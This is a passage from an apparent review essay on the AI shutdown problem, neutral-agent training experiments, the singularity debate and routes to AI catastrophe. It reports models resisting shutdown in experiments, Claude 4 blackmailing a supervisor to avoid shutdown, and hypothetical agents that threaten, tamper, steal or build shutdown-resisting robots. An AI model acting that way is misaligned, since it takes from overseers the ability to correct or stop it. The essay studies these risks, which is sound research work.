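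Tampering takes time and computing power, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to prevent shutdown. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which doesn't require much patience. Suppose also that it has no preference between finding 50 facts and shutting down at once, and finding 50, then finding none, then shutting down. Then the agent would give up the 50 facts to prevent an immediate shutdown and find 101 facts at the next step. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers could train impatient agents, but those would be worse at any task that takes a while.

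### Why not train agents to leave the button alone?

Thornley thinks that training an agent not to block people's way to the shutdown button can be at most part of the solution. Developers would penalise the agent whenever it did so, until it stopped. This targets the last of the First Theorem's conditions, which looks like the easiest to break. But the agent may learn only to dislike blocking people's way, and could still make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. No simple formula separates tampering from acceptable behaviour. An agent can avoid shutdown by manipulating its user or by satisfying them, for example, and only manipulation counts as resistance. Developers also couldn't tell whether the dislike was strong enough to hold when the agent saw an unusually good opportunity.

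Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the theorems less alarming. He compares an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it picks up on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is also evidence that continuing could end badly. Thorstad argues that we can get from the theorems to a catastrophe only by assuming that the agent cares so little about people that it would go ahead even after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues only that agents may not always do what we want.

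Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish this. But Thornley wants a shutdown button that works when training has failed to make the agent care about people's wishes, and an agent like that has no reason to behave like the dog. So they disagree mostly about how badly training could fail, which a theorem about preferences can't settle.

Tests on real models don't settle the question either. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three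 leading models by also explaining how to shut down. This suggests the models were mostly trying to finish the job. Unclear instructions are a less plausible explanation for another result, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

### Dropping completeness

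Thornley's own proposed solution is to give agents incomplete preferences. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while preferring mint with chips to plain mint. This is a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because the lack of preference remains when one option is slightly improved.

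Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is, roughly, the agent's whole life up to shutdown. If two trajectories differ in length, improving one of them, however much, does not make the agent prefer it. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. When an agent in training can choose between a short trajectory and a long one, it should therefore pick the length at random and then do as well as it can in that time.

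Thornley argues that the agent wouldn't also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Outside training, an agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so its actions only change how likely each length of time before shutdown is. If it has no preference between the lengths, it has no reason to give anything up to make one of them more likely. Similarly, someone who would be equally happy with any flavour on a prize wheel wouldn't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the spin. Thornley calls this unwillingness to give anything up "neutrality".

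He illustrates it with a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent would allow it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting does, whether shutdown comes early or late. The argument works only if resisting uses up some of the agent's resources, but Thornley thinks it almost always will, since it takes time, energy or computing power. If he is right, a neutral agent will allow shutdown even when its goals are terrible. He also expects neutrality to be easier to train than good goals, because "choose the length at random" is a much simpler lesson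 than "do what people want".

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example the agent has four moves, but it can press a button that delays shutdown by another four and lets it reach a more valuable coin. It plays the same grid 64 times in a row and can't remember earlier rounds. The researchers divide the value of the coins it collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. They then multiply the result by

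0.9^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*)

where *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, *i* is the number of the current round and *k* is how many lengths are available. With two lengths, repeating the first round's choice in the second round multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent with a memory could simply alternate. Without one, the best it can do is choose at random.

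The researchers measured neutrality by how random the choice of length was, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split. They measured usefulness by the share of coins the agent collected of those available in the length it chose. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and agents trained with the new reward scored 0.99 and 0.90. In real tasks nobody will know exactly how much an agent could have achieved, so the team also tried leaving out the division by that amount. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

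Each of these agents had to learn only one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With the two training algorithms they tried, neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for ordinary training. Usefulness was also higher, by 11% and 18%. They suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting their behaviour too closely to the training grids.

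A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt described a job and offered a good and a bad result for both a short run and a long one. Both models learned to choose almost evenly between the two good results. The researchers then tested them on a kind of question that hadn't come up in training. In one example, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, with a draft that would score 4, and a 40% chance of later shutdown, with a draft that would score 9. It can spend time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30%, which lowers the score by a point in either case. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would not do it.

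| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying | 62% | 30% |
| Qwen: questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama: average probability of paying | 42% | 23% |
| Llama: questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging, because the training never mentioned paying to change the odds. But a neutral agent should never pay, and these models still gave paying a probability of 23% to 30%. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths, so it may have learned something cruder than neutrality. Both models were also only answering questions about shutdown, with no real chance to avoid it.

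### Exploitation, recklessness and successors

Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that capable agents would remove gaps in their preferences, because the gaps leave them open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. It might swap the mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. People often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that avoids such losses must act as if it maximises expected utility.

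Thornley replied in "There are no coherence theorems" (2023) that no theorem proves this. An agent can keep its gaps and avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In his paper for the special issue, Adam Bales also rejects the argument that AI will avoid exploitation and so will maximise expected utility. Johan Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for preferences to depend on the past. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs the agent to be able to make a plan and stick to it, whether or not that's rational. This answers Gustafsson well, but it means developers also have to train the agent to stick to its plans. Thornley also admits that neutral agents violate another standard axiom, independence, which exposes them to a different kind of exploitation. They might change their preferences to escape it, though he expects that to be difficult,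 costly and easy to notice.

Thorstad questions how useful neutral agents would be, pointing out that an agent on the grids keeps choosing at random between a shorter and a longer run even if the longer one would bring in vastly more coins. The usefulness scores don't reflect this loss because they only compare the agent with others that chose the same length. Thornley answers that neutral agents can still invest in the future when they are uncertain about shutdown. They act as if nothing they do could change when it comes. If an agent can make $1 for its user now or $3 later, and will probably still be running later, it can wait for the $3.

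Being neutral about when it is shut down can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it is still running afterwards, it makes another $100. Working honestly is worth $100 on average and stealing about $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing. That may be fine for a theft, but it wouldn't help if the reckless act were itself the catastrophe. For existential risk, this looks like the proposal's most serious weakness.

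A neutral agent might also create other agents to help with its work, and those might resist shutdown. Thornley thinks it would most easily do this by copying itself, and the copies would be neutral too. But a commenter defending the proposal on LessWrong, under the post for *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, concedes that the design by itself doesn't guarantee this. A neutral agent would create other kinds of agents if doing so looked worthwhile however long it ran.

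Thornley describes a related case in which the agent is about to learn the result of a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the result is good news. If the robot costs nothing, the agent builds it, because the robot makes long runs more profitable on average and leaves short runs unchanged. In his example, the agent won't build the robot if it costs $1. He adds that a neutral agent won't give up anything to hide what it is doing, so people should usually notice in time, but they would be relying on their own vigilance as well as the agent's preferences.

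### Wanting shutdown, or deferring to people

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's final goal. People would control the switch, and the agent would do useful work to get them to use it. This deliberately gives up Thornley's requirement that the agent not try to cause its own shutdown. An attraction is that such an agent should switch itself off if it ever broke free of human control.

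An agent whose goal is to be switched off may have quicker ways to achieve it than doing useful work. Thornley and colleagues warn that it might misbehave so that people switch it off, or do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on. The risk of deliberate misbehaviour is greatest when the agent can't reach the switch itself, but that arrangement is also what makes it work for people. Thorstad drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown for a different reason. If an agent's actions were about to lead to a catastrophe, it might be good for the agent to encourage people to stop it.

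Another approach is to give the agent the goal of satisfying people's wishes but leave it uncertain what those wishes are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in a simple model that such an agent would let a person switch it off, because the person's attempt is evidence that they want it to stop. Thorstad's point about requests relies on the same idea. In "Off-switching not guaranteed", Sven Neth argues that uncertainty doesn't guarantee such deference. The agent might not value learning what people want, and even if it does, it might not be certain that their behaviour will reveal it. An agent that thinks the person at the switch is confused could carry on. Thornley and colleagues raise the more basic problem that developers would first have to give the agent the goal of serving people. If they could reliably do that, they would have much less need for a shutdown button.

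## The singularity hypothesis and other routes to catastrophe

A shutdown button only helps if people have time to notice a problem and press it. They might have very little time if AI systems start improving themselves. According to the singularity hypothesis, this self-improvement will soon leave people far behind. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks the hypothesis into three parts. The first is the quantity that grows, which is the general intelligence of AI systems. The second is that it grows at an accelerating rate as the systems redesign themselves. The third is that the growth continues until it causes a discontinuity in history, after which people's fate depends on the machines. Most advocates expect a machine several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person. Chalmers considers one as far beyond the cleverest human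 as that human is beyond a mouse.

Other critics have argued that general intelligence isn't a real quantity, or that AI won't reach the human level soon. Thorstad assumes, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense as a concept and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that self-improving AI would then quickly become far more intelligent than humans.

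### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. Most advocates have faster growth in mind, usually hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

In Bostrom's model, human effort alone would double a system's intelligence every 18 months. The system then begins to contribute as much effort as the people do, and its contribution rises with its intelligence, *I*. Each improvement also gets easier as the system gets smarter. If intelligence starts at 1, its growth is proportional to *I*(1 + *I*), where 1 is the human effort and the *I* in brackets is the system's own.

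| Month | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 1.9 | 25 |
| 18 | 2 | infinite |

Any such model must fail before the final row, so the important question is how far growth gets before then. Thorstad offers world population as a warning. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at about 11 billion.

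### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who defend the hypothesis. Such fast growth over such a long period is very unusual, so he thinks the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. Showing that an explosion is physically possible isn't enough. His other four reasons are meant to show why growth would slow.

Good ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem, whoever is working on it. But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014,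 because the industry spent enough extra money and labour to compensate. AI systems could also compensate if their numbers grew quickly enough.

Bottlenecks are also a good reason to doubt a thousandfold acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Mining materials, building chip factories and generating power are hard to speed up a thousandfold. But a tenfold acceleration would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

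Growth also runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes circuits overheat. Such limits mean that growth must stop at some point, but not necessarily near the human level.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains are linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected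 odds against a fixed opponent by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites advocates to propose a better measure, and until someone does, it's hard to say what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would mean.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Chalmers's argument relies on the proportionality thesis that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, each generation of AI could make at least as large an improvement as the last one did. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

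Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were available, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

Bostrom says intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. To get hyperbolic growth, he has to assume that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that systems double in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the history of computer hardware and software.

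Thorstad rejects both halves of that supposition. Doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence, and the effort behind the hardware doubling rose about eighteenfold, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising. Bostrom also describes ways progress might suddenly get easier, such as a single clever insight about software or a system that absorbs the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds some of these plausible as improvements but sees no reason to think they would add up to an explosion. He has shown that two leading arguments are too weak, though a better one may exist.

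### Rebooting the singularity

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, try to supply it. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their paper distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. The weak version requires a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but not the extreme growth that Thorstad disputes.

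Thorstad criticizes this move in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. He says the weak hypothesis drops both the acceleration and the superhuman intelligence, calls it "an entirely different claim", and accuses its defenders of backpedalling. He has a good case about the history of the term, since the standard definition from 2012 includes accelerating growth. But the weak claim could still be true, and a short burst of progress could be too fast for people to correct their mistakes.

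Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives growth but ideas get harder to find. In a simple model of this kind, the supply of computer chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research. If they make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

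Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. If the workforce has doubled, it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Growth is hyperbolic if *r* is above 1, exponential if *r* is 1, and slower than exponential if *r* is below 1.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed if twice the copies do twice the research | Time needed if twice the copies do 1.41 times the research |
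|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| 2.42 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The lowest and highest values of *r* here are the ends of a 90% interval that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took from work by Erdil and colleagues. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini's post about the paper pointed out that they had misprinted the lower end as 0.082. The corrected interval includes values on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from it whether progress would speed up or slow down.

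Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that twice as many copies do about twice as much research. Kirk-Giannini defends this by imagining a talented researcher called Ava. A laboratory that keeps hiring will eventually have to take less able people, but every copy of Ava is as able as the original. In the comments, a critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", because they would all have the same blind spots. As the last column shows, if *r* is 1.5, progress speeds up under Kirk-Giannini's assumption but slows down if twice as many copies do only 1.41 times as much research.

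The model also leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as good ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model driven by thinking alone will overstate the case for a singularity unless better software makes those experiments much cheaper. But a wider model can also include the feedback from economic growth, which can pay for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and it produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough.

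Even a real explosion might not follow the curve for long. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that each round of self-improvement takes some physical time. He argues that growth will probably stop being faster than exponential once developers can't shorten that time any further. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put a 60% probability on more than three years' worth of AI progress happening in one year once AI can fully automate AI research. That much progress would be enough for the weak hypothesis but far too little for Thorstad's definition.

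### A short burst or sustained growth?

A burst of faster progress is much easier to establish than growth sustained over many orders of magnitude. If the efficiency of AI software doubled every three months, the software would be sixteen times as efficient after a year, which would fit the weak hypothesis well. A thousandfold improvement would take ten doublings, or two and a half years at the same pace, and that growth would still be exponential rather than hyperbolic.

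*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data on AI research are weak and the models poorly specified. It finds some evidence of increasing returns, but describes that evidence as highly uncertain and recommends targeted experiments. Thorstad's reply to Chalmers also applies here, since a period of rapid growth doesn't show how long rapid growth will continue. But his historical examples of slowing research don't establish that AI research is slowing now.

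### If there is no explosion

Thorstad thinks that Bostrom's argument for catastrophe is much weaker without the singularity hypothesis. Bostrom expects one project to pull so far ahead that its AI can take control of the world. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such a lead, and Thorstad commends the attempt to do without one, but he says that arguments like it then face three difficulties.

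One difficulty for arguments that don't assume a singularity is that slower progress gives rivals time to compete with any AI that seeks power, and gives people time to react. Another is that less powerful systems may not be able to cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith lists abilities such as hacking, persuasion and control of weapons, but Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of ending humanity's prospects. The remaining difficulty is that the problem may not be urgent. If the danger is distant, later generations will know more and have more money to deal with it, and safety work on today's systems may be useless for theirs.

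Even the weak hypothesis would undercut the objection about urgency, because a short burst of progress could bring a distant danger much closer. The objection about rivals is also weaker than it seems, since many AI systems could together disempower people without any one of them ruling the world. Thorstad's question about capability is harder to answer, because Carlsmith's account of how damage would grow into permanent disempowerment is mostly an argument that correction might fail.

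### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a route to catastrophe without a sudden takeover. She calls a risk decisive if it would come as one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a nuclear war, and accumulative if it would build up as AI spreads through politics, the economy and the military. Each use of AI may do little harm, but many uses together weaken interdependent systems until those systems collapse under a shock that society would once have survived.

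Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, uses financial crises to explain accumulative catastrophe. Over decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a shock to one part of the system could spread to the rest. No powerful bank had to plan the crisis. Likewise, an accumulative catastrophe doesn't require AI systems to seek power or to be superintelligent, so most of the objections to Carlsmith and Bostrom don't apply to it.

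The analogy with financial crises still needs an account of why the damage would be permanent, because economies recover from such crises and humanity, by definition, doesn't recover from an existential catastrophe. The analogy is better at explaining how people could miss the danger. Vredenburgh suggests learning from central banks' stress tests, which measure how well banks would cope with a shock. Testing one AI model at a time wouldn't reveal a weakness that comes from systems depending on each other.

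### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask instead how humanity might survive. They consider an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways each could be false.

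They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a danger gets through only if it passes through every slice. The percentages below are illustrative, and each is the chance that a story comes true if the ones above it have failed.

| Survival story | Main obstacle | Chance it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | Rapid progress, with talent and money behind it | 20% | 80% |
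| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Each country gains by carrying on | 10% | 72% |
| Alignment: powerful AI has goals that let people survive | Competition for resources, and people's attempts to control AI | 40% | 43% |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Ever more powerful AI needs ever more reliable safeguards | 50% | 22% |

The final risk is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 22%. A person who was 99% sure of any one story could put the risk at 1% or less, whatever they thought of the others. Otherwise, it matters whether the failure of one story makes the failure of another more likely. If alignment failed because an AI had learned to deceive people, oversight would probably be harder too. Cutting oversight's chance of success from 50% to 20% would raise the total risk to about 35%.

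Cappelen and colleagues think their approach makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive, rather than only criticise stories of disaster. Leonard Dung objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, which would make the estimate of risk too high. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out some routes to catastrophe, which would make it too low. Dung suggests using the two kinds of estimate as an upper and a lower bound.

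He also proposes a missing story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story in their replies. If half of all AI systems were aligned and the two groups bargained peacefully, people might end up with about half the world's resources, which is safer than a 50% chance of getting everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing. But the groups might fight, or the misaligned systems might be more capable because alignment can limit what a system can do. In the example above, giving the fifth story a 20% chance would lower the risk from 22% to 17%.

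They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Anyone who lists the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party, will probably get a good estimate even if the list is incomplete. The comparison is too comforting, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has ever seen a species live alongside machines much more capable than itself.

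Vredenburgh objects that the model leaves out a future in which people survive with miserably low wellbeing because AI systems have taken most of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues agree that their definition excludes this future, but they doubt it is very likely. They question why competition that drove AI systems to leave people with barely enough to live on would stop there.

Her more serious objection, about accumulative risk, is that a technical plateau might not save humanity, because fairly weak AI could still make society fragile if it were used everywhere. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI caused extinction over centuries, it would have been powerful enough to threaten humanity, so this wouldn't count as a technical plateau. This reply keeps the model consistent but makes the plateau story harder to believe, because AI would have to stop improving before it became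 dangerous even through slow and widespread use. Anyone who takes accumulative risk seriously should therefore give the story a lower probability.

She also doubts that governments would reach a cultural plateau by careful reasoning. A precautionary principle requires them to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm, but it doesn't specify whether to judge each AI system separately or all of them together. If a hundred releases each carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, each might look acceptable even though the combined risk would be about 10%. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh points out that the accident would have to be bad enough to change policy without itself being the catastrophe, and that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims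 as a means. In their reply to another commentary, Cappelen and colleagues say they support responding to accidents, not causing them.
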